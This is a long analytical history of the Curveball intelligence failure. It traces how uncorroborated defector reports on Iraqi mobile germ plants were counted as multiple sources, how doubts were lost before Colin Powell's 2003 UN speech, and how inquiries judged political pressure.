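By October 2002 the agencies had made this reasoning part of their official judgment. They wrote in the estimate that they were seeing "only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" because of Iraq's vigorous denial and deception. They listed "We are not detecting portions of these weapons programs" among their high-confidence judgments, and asserted that Iraq had a national programme of denial and deception for biological weapons.

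The Senate committee asked for the intelligence behind that last claim and received nothing to show that such a programme existed in 2002. Some of the material it received was about code words. One of them, "project 600", referred to germ work at Abu Ghurayb before the 1991 war. A 1997 report said that Djerf al-Nadaf had a codename, "313". This may have made the site look suspicious before Curveball mentioned it, but the committee noted that a codename did not necessarily mean biological weapons.

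Analysts would have taken a truck in a satellite image as confirmation of the story, and they took a missing truck as a sign that Iraq had moved it. They could explain the wall as a decoy, and the CIA tended to dismiss Iraqi denials as the party line. Each explanation was possible, but together they make it hard to say what, short of a search of the whole country, could have changed the analysts' minds.

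Few people were looking for contrary evidence. A CIA operations officer who became deputy chief of the agency's task force on Iraqi weapons in the summer of 2002 told the Senate committee that the task force did not focus on biological weapons. The analysts felt fairly certain they knew what the programme looked like and regarded the issue as largely "wrapped up".

### The analysts' defence

A WINPAC analyst told the commission that nothing was "obviously wrong" with Curveball's information. The analysts could also point out that Iraq had deceived inspectors about biological weapons, and that an earlier search had failed to find what was there. Anyone who concluded in 1994 that Iraq had never had an offensive programme would have been wrong.

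The analysts who wrote the 2002 estimate were right to think that Iraq was still hiding something about its biological weapons. According to *Bulk BW Agents*, an annex to the Iraq Survey Group's final report, the regime probably never declared thousands of litres of the anthrax it had made before 1991. When Iraq admitted to the programme in 1995, the people involved decided not to reveal where they had moved and destroyed some of the stocks. Iraqi officials kept up this deception even after the invasion.

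The analysts were wrong about what Iraq was hiding. The staff of Rihab Taha, the microbiologist whom Curveball named as his boss, had dumped deactivated anthrax at Radwaniyah, in an area surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks and within sight of a presidential palace. They said they hadn't declared it mainly because they were afraid the regime would find out. To an outsider, their secrecy would have looked much like an effort to hide a weapon. The Iraq Survey Group thought it very unlikely that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until the war.

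The inspectors' success against Iraqi deception in 1995 also differed from the Curveball case. They had evidence of Iraq's imports of growth medium, not just the argument that Iraq was good at hiding things. For the trucks, analysts had two handwritten notes, Curveball's account, and the accounts of a few other informants.

Checking that nothing in a report is "obviously wrong" is a fair way to decide whether it deserves more work. Curveball's reports easily passed this test, and WINPAC would have been foolish to throw them away in 2000. But a false story can pass it too, so the standard is much too low for telling a president that a country has biological weapons.

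At first the agencies qualified their judgment. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In October 2001 WINPAC, again relying on Curveball, judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. The Los Angeles Times reported that the caveats disappeared after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, without any new intelligence on Iraq's germ weapons. The commission blamed the final error mainly on the analysts' strong assumptions about Iraq, which led them to accept Curveball's reporting as enough for a judgment of "high confidence".

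## How other reports came to look like confirmation

In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies attributed their judgment that Iraq had mobile germ plants to "multiple sources". Three people besides Curveball had described mobile facilities to intelligence officers, but by the WMD Commission's count, each had supplied only one report on the subject, while Curveball had supplied about 100.

Corroboration is evidence that would stand even if the original source were lying, so one honest witness who had seen the trucks would have supported Curveball's story more than another hundred reports from Curveball. Readers of the estimate could not tell whether the agencies had such a witness. The CIA had used similar wording in July 2002, when it told senior policymakers that Iraq had transportable plants "according to defectors". There were three defectors, including Curveball, and the Defense HUMINT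 Service had declared one of them a fabricator two months earlier.

Some people inside the CIA understood how little other evidence there was. The aide who drafted the December 2002 memorandum on Curveball told the commission that, apart from Curveball, the biological weapons case had one other human source, "but not much more".

### The second asylum seeker

In June 2001 another Iraqi asylum seeker told American intelligence, through Defense HUMINT, that Iraq had transportable facilities for biological weapons. He was the émigré in the December memorandum who said Iraq was filling munitions from a mobile plant near Baghdad.

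He went further than Curveball, who, according to the German account, had never seen a plant produce anything. An analyst using one man's claims to confirm the other's should have asked about this difference. But in Washington it seems to have mattered more that both men had mentioned mobile plants.

In October 2003 the man flatly contradicted what he had said. By then American forces had occupied Iraq and found no such plant, which makes his second version much easier to believe. The recantation alone does not prove that he had lied, because people sometimes withdraw true statements, out of fear for instance. CIA analysts asked Defense HUMINT to find out why he had changed his account, but the commission still had no answer when it reported in March 2005. Defense HUMINT never recalled or corrected the original report.

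### The fabricator whose report came back

Ahmad Chalabi's exile group, the Iraqi National Congress, received American money and wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. In early 2002 its representatives in Washington introduced the DIA to Mohammad Harith, who said he had bought seven refrigerated trucks for the Iraqi government to turn into laboratories. After questioning him in February, Defense HUMINT sent out a report that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors.

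The officer who questioned Harith thought that he had embellished much of his account and that someone had apparently coached him. Before the report went out, somebody removed the remark about coaching and added that Harith had passed a lie-detector test. Such a test records physical signs of stress, and a liar who has rehearsed his story may not show any.

A foreign intelligence service and the CIA's Directorate of Operations judged Harith a fabricator, and Defense HUMINT warned the other agencies in May 2002 at their recommendation. *America's Chalabi Legacy* (Parry, 2015) quotes the warning, which described Harith as "a fabricator/provocateur" whom the Iraqi National Congress had coached before he met Western intelligence officers. The system had worked well up to this point, exposing him within about three months.

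By July analysts were using Harith's report again. It contributed to the October estimate and then to Colin Powell's speech at the United Nations. Parry quotes the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Use by the Intelligence Community of Information* (2006), which found that the estimate and five CIA assessments had cited Harith "as corroborating other source reporting".

This happened because Defense HUMINT had issued a fabrication notice, which warns that a source invents things, but had not issued a recall to withdraw the reports he had already produced. It had no procedure for reissuing a fabricator's old reports with a warning, and it did not attach the notice electronically to Harith's report. An analyst who looked up mobile laboratories that summer could therefore find the report without finding the notice.

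The analyst would have had to remember the notice and realise that it applied to this report. That was difficult, because a report does not always make clear which source it came from. Agencies conceal their sources' identities for good reasons, but here the concealment also kept analysts from recognising a fabricator.

A Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the notice attended meetings at the CIA on February 2 and 3, 2003, where officials went over the intelligence for Powell's speech. He did not object to Harith's information and later said he had not known that Harith was its source. The commission concluded that Defense HUMINT had not prepared properly for the meetings.

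Recalling a report was a normal thing for an agency to do. In April 2003, after the CIA learned that three reports about Iraq buying uranium from Niger rested on forged documents, it recalled all three. It had taken about six months to examine the forgeries properly, so this was hardly a model of speed, but an analyst who looked up the Niger reports afterwards had a much better chance of learning that they were worthless. (By March 2005 Defense HUMINT had begun attaching such notices to a fabricator's old reports, and the CIA's director was working on procedures for all the agencies.)

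Official investigators disagreed about how much Harith mattered. The WMD Commission reported that sources from the Iraqi National Congress had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments. According to a press account reproduced by ShadowSpear (2006), the Senate committee found that such sources directly influenced the estimate's judgment on mobile laboratories. Both findings can be correct. Without Harith's report, the agencies would probably have reached the same judgment, because they still had Curveball. But they would have had one fewer source to justify the word "multiple", and officials who doubted Curveball might have asked more questions.

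Britain also received Harith's report. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), which examined British decisions on the war, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) never issued the report to the rest of the government. The British therefore had no need to recall it, and it did not enter their classified assessments or their public dossier on Iraqi weapons.

### Fermenters for animal feed

Much less is public about the remaining American source. The unclassified version of the commission's report contains one sentence about him, which states that he reported mobile fermentation units mounted on trucks and railway cars. CIA analysts cited him as one reason they kept their confidence in Curveball after the British expressed doubts in April 2002.

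A fermenter is a vessel for growing microbes, including harmless ones. Whether this man's account supported Curveball's claims depends on what he said the units were for, which the public version omits. A British report from the same year shows how much the stated purpose could matter.

The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the report of Robin Butler's inquiry, traces how Britain used the claims about mobile plants. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which writes Britain's joint intelligence assessments, first used them in April 2000. It cited a new source who reported through a foreign intelligence service, and described six "mobile production centres", one still under construction. One centre had reportedly made 20 to 30 tonnes of biological material in four months. That figure is surprisingly specific if Curveball had never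 seen a plant in operation, as the Germans later insisted.

By March 2002 the JIC was describing seven mobile plants, six that moved by road and one by rail. It fairly described the intelligence it had as technically credible but uncorroborated.

In September 2002 SIS received a report from a source it trusted, who was passing on claims from a new informant. The informant said that Iraq had designed mobile fermentation systems for the military, supposedly to make single-cell protein for people and animals to eat. He was suspicious about their real purpose, but he did not connect them with biological warfare.

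His suspicion was reasonable, because single-cell protein had been the cover story for Iraq's biological weapons plant at Al Hakam. But Iraq had also worked on real production lines for the protein. The British committee thought the new report gave "a degree of corroboration" to the original source, which seems right if the degree was small. The report made it more likely that Iraq had built mobile fermenters, but it did not show whether anyone had used them to make weapons.

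The claim began as an informant's doubts about some feed equipment and grew stronger as it moved towards the public. On September 9 the JIC wrote that the fermentation systems "could produce BW [biological warfare] agent". In the dossier of September 24, the government called them "mobile laboratories for military use, corroborating earlier reports" about germ production. Speaking of mobile biological weapons plants the same day, Prime Minister Tony Blair told the House of Commons that intelligence "confirms that [Iraq] has now got such facilities".

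The informant may also have had an interest in the outcome. In 2002 SIS issued several reports on chemical and biological weapons from an established source quoting a new informant, and it warned readers that the new informant had links to Iraqi opposition groups. The Iraq Inquiry does not say whether he was the man who described the fermenters, though the two are described in similar terms. If he was, the British had good evidence that the established source was honest but much less reason to trust the man who told him the story.

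The American source and the British informant may be the same person. Both described fermentation systems for road and rail in almost the same words. Neither government's inquiry links them, so this remains a guess. If it is correct, London and Washington had the same ambiguous report, and each could have taken the other's copy as support.

The Iraq Inquiry noted that all the JIC's assessments that Iraq was actually producing biological agent rested on the reports of mobile plants. The Committee of Privy Counsellors still considered it reasonable for the JIC to have mentioned those reports in March and September 2002. That verdict is sensible, since the JIC mostly described the evidence with care, but it does not excuse the dossier's wording. The Iraq Inquiry found that from late 2001 the government's public statements generally conveyed more certainty than the JIC's assessments did.

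### Many services, one man's reports

Foreign governments' views also reassured American analysts. In the December 2002 memorandum, McLaughlin's aide wrote that the American agencies and several foreign services had judged Curveball credible "after an exhaustive review". As evidence, he cited the services' favourable verdict at their 2001 meeting.

Those services were all judging what Curveball had told the BND, rather than contributing separate witnesses. The BND had refused both the British and the Americans direct access to him, according to the BBC's *Chilcot report*. Experts from several countries could check whether the equipment Curveball described made sense, but none of them could learn from the BND's summaries whether he had ever worked on it.

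The meeting would have been more useful if some of the services had contributed their own evidence. One hinted that it had some. According to the memorandum, this service had recently reaffirmed its favourable view of Curveball but declined to give details of sources who might corroborate him. The CIA could not tell whether these sources existed, or whether they had heard the story indirectly from Curveball. Such an endorsement is worth something if the service has a good record, but it should count for far less than a source the CIA could examine.

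The endorsements were also weaker than they looked in the memorandum. By April 2002 the British had pointed out inconsistencies in Curveball's reporting, though they still officially backed it. The aide noted that the service that had hosted the 2001 meeting might be lowering its opinion of Curveball. He put this near the end, in a question-and-answer section, after the statement that everyone had found Curveball credible.

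Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when one source's claim returns by another route and someone counts it as a second source. The Americans and the Germans also seem to have drawn confidence in Curveball from each other. The Americans relied on the BND's trust in him, while the BND could point to the three or four confirming sources that the Americans had mentioned. If these were the men described above, the Germans were relying on an asylum seeker who later recanted, a coached fabricator and a man who had reported some fermenters. The Germans would have had little reason to feel reassured if they had known this, but there is no sign that the Americans told them.

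### From biological to chemical weapons

Curveball said nothing important about chemical weapons, yet his reports made analysts more confident that Iraq had them. The October 2002 estimate put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons and asserted that production had resumed, although the agencies admitted they had "little specific information" about the stockpile. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

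The main evidence was satellite images of a distinctive type of tanker truck at ammunition depots. Iraq had used these trucks when it moved chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts inferred that it was doing so again. They inferred from the number of trucks that the army already had chemical weapons in the field, and from this that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. They should have considered more carefully whether the trucks carried water or were there in case of fire.

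Each of these steps depended on the one before. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that the trucks mean chemical weapons, 80 percent sure of the second step if the first is right, and 80 percent sure of the third if the second is right. The chance that the whole argument holds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the commission criticised analysts for building one assessment on another "without carrying forward the uncertainty" of each layer.

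The agencies had also begun photographing suspect Iraqi sites more often in March 2002. Analysts started to notice more truck movements the same month, so some of the apparent increase may have come from the extra photographs. Reports from informants added little, since the agencies considered none of them "highly reliable". One came from a defector who claimed that Iraq was making tons of nerve agent in mobile laboratories.

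Some of the chemical weapons analysts doubted that Iraq had a large stockpile, but the commission found that the reports of a hidden, mobile biological programme pushed them "in the other direction". One CIA analyst said that "much of the CW [chemical weapons] confidence" had been "built on the BW [biological weapons] confidence".

A government that goes to great trouble to hide one banned programme is more likely to be hiding another. But the evidence that Iraq was hiding a biological programme came mostly from Curveball. The chemical analysts could reasonably have become slightly more confident that Iraq also had a chemical programme, if they had allowed for the chance that he was wrong. Instead, they relied on colleagues who had already turned his uncertain story into a firm judgment.

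The estimate was misleading because the agencies had already used one of their conclusions about Iraq's biological and chemical weapons to support the other, and readers could hardly have detected this. A member of Congress who read that Iraq had both kinds of weapons would naturally have taken these as two separate findings, each making the other more believable.

Two of British intelligence's sources produced more than 80 percent of the human reports that influenced the Joint Intelligence Committee's views on Iraqi concealment. The Butler inquiry believed that officials would have tended to trust both men on concealment because they thought them reliable on other matters. But a source's reliability could vary by subject. One of the Secret Intelligence Service's best sources reported accurately on some important issues, but on chemical and biological stocks he could only repeat what his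 contacts in Baghdad told him.

### Did the idea begin with the inspectors?

In a paper that Secrecy News published in 2006, Leitenberg suggested that the circle might have been even larger. He proposed that the idea of mobile laboratories had passed from a UN weapons inspector to Chalabi, then to Curveball, and then to the CIA.

The inspector was Scott Ritter, whose job at UNSCOM was to work out how Iraq was evading inspections. He met Chalabi in London in January and July 1998, hoping the exiles had informants inside Iraq who could help. Ritter told Chalabi that he suspected Iraq had mobile laboratories because they would explain why inspectors had found nothing. Leitenberg thought it conceivable that the CIA had earlier asked Ritter to look into such vehicles. If so, the CIA would have received its own suspicion back as a defector's testimony.

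Ritter believed something like this had happened. "We made that up!" he told the New Yorker, adding that Chalabi had then "fabricated a source for the mobile labs". In a later book he wrote that Curveball's information was strikingly similar to the speculation he had shared with Chalabi.

Ritter's admission is fairly good evidence that he gave Chalabi the idea, because it reflects badly on him. There is no comparable evidence that Chalabi passed it to Curveball. The CIA's post-war investigations found no connection between Curveball and the Iraqi National Congress, although Curveball's brother had reportedly been Chalabi's bodyguard. The Senate committee thought the evidence insufficient to settle the matter, and Leitenberg himself called the sequence only a "possible chain".

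Curveball's behaviour in Germany also counts against the theory that Chalabi sent him there with a story about germ factories, because he began with a different story, about embezzlement. Somebody might have coached him in the camp, but nobody has produced evidence of that either.

The similarity that struck Ritter proves little, because Curveball could have found the idea elsewhere. UN inspectors had discussed mobile plants since 1992. An Iraqi general, al-Sa'adi, told them in 1996 that he had suggested mobile production before 1990, so Ritter was wrong to imply that the inspectors had invented it. A 1997 book by the American writer Richard Preston also featured mobile germ production, and Leitenberg later noted that he should have mentioned it. Curveball had also worked among Iraqi engineers who might have heard of such proposals in Iraq.

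Leitenberg's theory fits Harith much better. The Iraqi National Congress introduced Harith to the Americans and, according to the fabrication notice, had coached him. The group's leader had heard Ritter's theory four years earlier. Harith's coaches could therefore have taken the idea from Ritter, though no published evidence shows that they did. If they did, American analysts in 2002 were using a UN inspector's guess to support Curveball's story.

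## How doubts were lost before the UN speech

By October 2002, Curveball's reports had convinced the weapons analysts but not everyone who knew about him. Over the next four months, CIA officers who dealt with the Germans raised doubts in meetings, e-mails and cables. None of these doubts reached Secretary of State Colin Powell before he described the mobile biological weapons plants to the UN Security Council. The October estimate had given him no reason to look for doubts, because the agencies had dropped their earlier qualifications about Curveball's claims.

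### From "suggests" to "has"

The agencies were cautious in a December 2000 paper for the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy. They cited "credible reporting from a single source" and said they could not confirm production. They also called the information about mobile plants "unconfirmed", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

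These qualifications disappeared in less than two years. In October 2001 WINPAC wrote that Iraq "continues to produce" biological agents. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* says Curveball's claims took on new importance after the September 11 attacks, when the Bush administration adopted a policy of pre-empting threats. In late September 2002 George Tenet, the CIA director, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed the ability to make biological agents in mobile units. The October estimate stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", whereas every earlier assessment had said only that Iraq could have biological weapons. The agencies listed this among their "high confidence" judgments, with no judgment on biological weapons under moderate or low confidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence attributed the firmer wording on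 mobile plants to further reports from Curveball and to other sources who seemed to confirm them. But Curveball's last report had gone out in September 2001, a year before the estimate.

Hurried editing seems to have removed some of the doubts. In May 2002 the White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons. In September senators asked for a classified estimate, which the agencies produced in about three weeks. Officials worked on both documents at once, and the WMD Commission found that they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's key judgments while trying to make the two match. The agencies kept the word "assess" in the body of the estimate, where they wrote that Iraq had some biological agent. A CIA analyst later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the flat statement in the key judgments should have carried the same caveat. But hurried editing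 does not explain why the agencies chose "high confidence" or attributed the claim about mobile plants to "multiple sources".

In December 2000 the agencies called Curveball's reporting "credible", which was a judgment about its technical plausibility. In October 2002 they called the man himself "a credible source", which made it look as though they had judged him honest.

A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker was even more misleading. It described one source on the mobile plants as "credible" and another as "of undetermined reliability". Because the two phrases look like grades on the same scale, the policymaker would naturally have concluded that the CIA had determined the first source's reliability, which it had not.

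### The warnings before the estimate

The first warning of this period came in early 2001, when the BND complained that Curveball was "out of control". WINPAC learned of the complaint because its main analyst on Iraqi biological weapons had close relations with the CIA's Counterproliferation Division, which received most of the cables about Curveball. The WMD Commission thought such early signs suggested unstable behaviour more than lying, which is fair, since a difficult informant may be telling the truth. However, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the CIA had withheld important information about his reliability from analysts who needed it.

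In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that it was "not convinced that Curveball is a wholly reliable source". The CIA's analysts saw this warning but kept their confidence in him, and the British made it easier to dismiss by continuing to back his reporting officially. The October estimate did not mention the British doubts or the trouble the Germans were having with him.

The most serious warning came over lunch in Washington in late September or early October 2002. James Pavitt, who headed the CIA's Directorate of Operations, wanted American officers to meet Curveball. His office asked Tyler Drumheller, the chief of the European division, to pass the request to the BND's representative. By Drumheller's account, the representative replied, "You don't want to see him because he's crazy." The representative said he had attended some of the debriefings, and that Curveball had had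 a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. He added that the BND would officially deny all of this to avoid embarrassment.

Drumheller told the commission that he had passed the remarks to Pavitt's office, WINPAC and Margaret Henoch, who worked under him. But he thought the remarks were "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence about biological weapons and could not imagine that Curveball was "it". The estimate went to press at about the same time.

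John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, argued in 2005 that if the German had really said this, the operations officers should have put it in a formal notice at once and withdrawn some or all of the reports. His criticism is reasonable, because a written warning might have reached the people drafting the estimate. But a private remark that the BND had said it would deny was an awkward basis for a formal notice.

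According to Tenet's memoir, which Prados summarises, the German representative said several years later that he had never called Curveball a fabricator, and had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. This denial does not help much to decide between the two men, because Drumheller says the German had told him to expect one.

### The meeting of December 19

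In December 2002 CIA officials learned that the president or another senior figure would soon give a speech about Iraq's weapons. McLaughlin's executive assistant called a meeting for December 19 to "resolve precisely how we judge Curveball's reporting". Henoch, a WINPAC analyst and an officer from the Counterproliferation Division attended, but McLaughlin did not.

Henoch argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the CIA should not rely on him. She pointed out that his reporting improved markedly over time, then declined after he received the German equivalent of a green card. This pattern was good evidence about his motives, and assessing it required no knowledge of fermenters. She told the commission that she had also repeated what the German said at lunch. The WINPAC analyst defended Curveball, citing his technical detail and another source's support. Both women described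 the exchange as fairly heated.

The assistant sided with the analyst. He regarded her as the "master" of the case and looked to her for answers, although he understood that Henoch did not think Curveball's reporting was sound. Henoch was questioning Curveball's honesty, which her directorate had more experience judging than WINPAC did. The assistant's deference would have made sense if the dispute had been about a technical question, such as whether a truck could hold a fermenter.

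The next day the assistant drafted the memorandum that gave five reasons for believing Curveball. He acknowledged "legitimate questions" about the source's truthfulness, but said the CIA could not resolve them because the Germans refused access. The passages that the commission published do not mention a breakdown or a possible fabricator. He sent the draft, which softened Henoch's objections, to the WINPAC analyst who had argued against her, and apparently no one else received it. He said he would have used it to brief McLaughlin, who did not remember hearing about the meeting.

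Henoch said that she and Drumheller also took their concerns to Pavitt and his deputy, Stephen Kappes, within a day or so. By her account, Pavitt told her that she was not qualified to judge Curveball and should leave that to the analysts. Pavitt did not recall the conversation but told the commission he would have agreed that it was the analysts' decision. The Defense HUMINT Service had taken much the same position when it called itself a "conduit", but officers in Pavitt's directorate had tried to assess the source.

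On December 20, a cable from Berlin relayed a letter to Tenet from the head of the BND, who again refused to let Americans meet Curveball and said that Curveball would not go public. Tenet later wrote that he had never seen the letter and had heard only that the Germans had cleared use of the material. By his account, the letter went to Drumheller, whose division had complained of being ignored, and the division did not forward it.

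### The last two weeks

On January 24, 2003, CIA headquarters asked its station in Germany to send transcripts of Curveball's interviews within three days, because the president planned to use his information. The station replied on January 27 that it was still trying to get them and that nobody had been able to verify his claims. It called the source "problematical" and urged "the most serious consideration" before anyone used him on "such an important, key topic", but left the decision to headquarters. The next day President Bush told Congress that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Drumheller said he had tried to get the passage removed.

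Drumheller then sent McLaughlin's assistant an e-mail by Henoch, which said that the Germans "cannot vouch for the validity of the information" and feared that Curveball might not have had direct access to what he described. These warnings should have worried anyone preparing to use him in public, but the e-mail began with the problems of locating him and getting him to cooperate, and also discussed how to protect his family and hide the German connection. The word "fabricator" does not appear in the text that the commission printed. Henoch had been similarly restrained in her December e-mail, which said that the Germans had "developed some doubts about him".

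The commission observed that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when officials wrote it down and as it rose through the CIA. The doubters were partly responsible, because an officer e-mailing a superior's office naturally prefers a statement he can defend to an alarming remark from a private lunch. But a reader who had not heard the remark could easily have mistaken the e-mail for a report on a difficult informant.

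The assistant told Drumheller that McLaughlin would talk to the analysts. McLaughlin remembered doing so in January or February. He said that the analyst responsible for Iraqi biological weapons at WINPAC, the office whose judgment he was checking, strongly assured him that the reporting was credible.

In a memorandum on February 3, the assistant asked Drumheller for a last report on Curveball's "current status/whereabouts". He explained that the CIA wanted to avoid "unwelcome surprises", such as public statements by Curveball or press stories about his credibility. He also asked how people in Germany might react in the days after the speech. These were sensible questions about how the case might be discredited in public, but he did not ask in the memorandum whether Curveball was telling the truth.

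### The doctor's e-mail

The Defense Department doctor who had met Curveball in May 2000 received a draft of the speech's biological section on February 2 or 3. He had often discussed his doubts with analysts and now decided he had to put them on record. On February 4 he wrote to the deputy chief of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons.

He said he believed he was still the only American official to have had direct access to Curveball, whom the speech used as the "backbone" of the case for mobile plants. He mentioned Curveball's hangover and asked how thoroughly anyone had vetted him. He also said the Germans had been trying to establish whether Curveball "was who he said he was".

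The doctor's e-mail, which identified most of the problems with the evidence for the trucks, also questioned the supporting sources. He wrote that the second man's reporting had inconsistencies, and that "we sure didn't give much credence" to it when it arrived. He dismissed the Iraqi National Congress source as someone the agencies had already "deemed a fabricator", adding, "Need I say more?"

The deputy chief invited the doctor to come and talk, but reminded him that the war was "going to happen regardless" of anything Curveball had told the Germans. He thought "the Powers That Be" were probably not very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. But he said that "in the interest of Truth" they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning if the doctor honestly had reservations.

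The deputy chief told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had no inside knowledge of war plans: "My source of information was the Washington Post." He said he had been trying to calm a friend down. The two men met that evening. The doctor recalled the deputy chief telling him that the speech was too far along for his concerns, but the deputy chief did not remember whether he had said so. He believed he took no further action, because he thought his superiors and the analysts already knew about the doctor's concerns and had resolved them. He took the remark about a fabricator as exaggeration, though Defense HUMINT had issued its fabrication notice nine months earlier.

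His explanation is believable. The doctor had raised his doubts so often that his colleagues treated them as old news, although nobody had answered them. But the deputy chief's first thought about the e-mail was that the truth about Curveball would make no difference to the war, which would have given him less reason to interrupt the preparations for a speech the next day.

### What Tenet and McLaughlin knew

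Drumheller says he personally warned the CIA's top two officials, but both deny it. The table sets out the disputed conversations, mostly as the WMD Commission recorded them.

| Occasion | Drumheller's account | The other account | Evidence from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Powell's draft, late January 2003 | He crossed out the material from Curveball and telephoned McLaughlin's assistant | The assistant recalls neither the call nor the marked draft | An operations officer remembers Drumheller objecting to Curveball, and says he e-mailed the concerns to another of McLaughlin's aides |
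| Meeting with McLaughlin, the same afternoon | He said Curveball might be a fabricator, and McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true" | McLaughlin remembers no such meeting, and his official calendar shows none | Henoch and Pavitt remember Drumheller telling them about it |
| Telephone call from Tenet, February 4 | At about midnight he said the German reporting had problems, and Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted | Tenet says he rang in the early evening for a telephone number, and that they did not discuss Curveball | Both agree that Tenet rang for the number |

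Drumheller's claim that McLaughlin heard at least some doubts about Curveball is better supported than the denials. McLaughlin recalled asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball, which suggests that somebody had given him a reason to ask. He also remembered his assistant mentioning in passing that there were some issues with Curveball. The commission was confident that doubts had reached him "in one way or another", but less sure that he had heard the full case against the source. Henoch and Pavitt can confirm only what Drumheller told them, since neither was in the room.

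The telephone call is harder to judge because nobody else heard it. *Tenet was set up — or is (still) taking the fall. Or…* (Babcock, 2005) reposts a news report that quotes a seven-page statement Tenet issued in April 2005. Tenet called it "stunning and deeply disturbing" that nobody had brought him the information, if it was true. But even in Drumheller's version, the warning was weak. He told Tenet, who was tired and had rung about something else, that the reporting from one foreign service had problems. Tenet could have agreed without realising that Drumheller meant the eyewitness in the next day's speech.

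Powell's chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, alleged that somebody had intentionally misled Powell. Tenet called the idea "repugnant" and said he would never have let Powell make a false statement in front of the world, according to ABC News' *Former CIA Chief Denies Accusations He Misled Powell Before Iraq Invasion*. The available evidence can be explained without deliberate deception. Drumheller and Pavitt knew that Curveball was a troublesome source but said they had not realised how much the agencies depended on him. Pavitt told reporters there had been "yelling and screaming about this guy", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Intelligence report sparks CIA feud* (2005). Yet he did not share his own doubts with Tenet, because he learned only after the invasion that Curveball was "of such import".

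McLaughlin knew that Curveball was important, but says he did not know that Curveball might be a liar. WINPAC's analysts knew that Curveball was important and that his claims were in doubt, but they believed him. If these accounts are true, only the analysts knew enough to warn Powell, and they saw no need to.

### What Powell told the Security Council

Powell made an unusual effort to keep bad intelligence out of the speech. He and his staff spent several days at CIA headquarters going through the draft item by item. A State Department official who took part told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that Powell wanted corroboration for everything and that "single source information did not go in the speech". One CIA analyst and one CIA official said they had never heard of that rule. The State Department's own intelligence bureau marked 38 items in the draft as weak or unsubstantiated,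 and Powell's team removed or fixed 28 of them.

Requiring corroboration did not keep Curveball's claims out of the speech, because other sources appeared to support them. On February 5, 2003, with Tenet sitting behind him, Powell told the Security Council that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources". He cited four for the mobile plants. The first was Curveball, whom Powell described as an "eyewitness", an Iraqi chemical engineer who had supervised one of the plants. Powell said he had been present while the plant was producing biological agents, and had been at the site in 1998 when an accident killed 12 technicians. The other three sources were a civil engineer, a man who described units on trailers and rail cars, and a defector whom Defense HUMINT had declared a fabricator.

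The German officers who had handled Curveball told the Los Angeles Times that they were shocked. They said he had not witnessed the production or the accident. The senior officer on the case recalled thinking "Mein Gott!" because the BND had always told the Americans that the story was unproven. However, the BND had given permission in December to use the material publicly, and its officers had good reason in 2005 to emphasise their caution.

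The review at the CIA may even have increased Powell's trust in Curveball. Wilkerson said senior CIA officials told Powell the main source had been injured in the accident, which "gave more credibility to it". Powell said Tenet and his top deputies had personally assured him that the intelligence on the trucks was solid.

President Bush went further in a radio address that month. He said "first-hand witnesses" had told the United States about at least seven mobile factories, though the Germans said Curveball had seen only one.

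### The dispute over political pressure

Both official American inquiries looked for analysts who had changed their judgments to please the administration, and neither found any. Pat Roberts, the chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, appealed at least nine times for people to come forward. The committee's staff also asked analysts directly whether anyone had pressed them about Iraq's weapons, and none said yes. An analyst who stood up at a hearing was complaining about a dispute over Cuba. Vice President Dick Cheney visited the CIA about five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003, but analysts who met him said he asked probing questions and did not push them towards an answer.

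The WMD Commission reached the same conclusion after questioning the analysts in detail. The analysts said they had believed what they wrote, and many could not see how anyone with the same evidence could have concluded otherwise.

Critics answered that the inquiries had not looked hard enough at the politicians. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) accused the commission of treating the leaders who ordered and presented the claims as "passive victims". It cited as evidence the removal of two CIA analysts who had questioned the agency's claims. The analysts were removed after the invasion, so their removal is better evidence of the CIA's reluctance to admit a mistake than of how the mistake arose.

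The Senate inquiry had limits. The White House refused to hand over the president's daily intelligence briefs, and Tenet refused to provide drafts of the estimate's biological section. The committee also postponed examining whether officials' public statements had matched the intelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*, the CIA withheld its early versions of Powell's speech. The committee did not ask for a document of more than 40 pages in which Cheney's office set out the case it wanted Powell to make. These gaps leave much unknown about how politicians used the intelligence. They matter less for understanding what the analysts thought, because the committee had thousands of pages and more than 200 interviews on that subject.

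People may also have been unwilling to complain on the record. A team of former officials led by Richard Kerr, which reviewed the Iraq intelligence for the CIA, told the committee that some individuals had informally described the constant questioning as pressure. The team would not name them and could not say whether their complaints concerned weapons or terrorism. It still concluded that nobody had changed a judgment because of the questioning.

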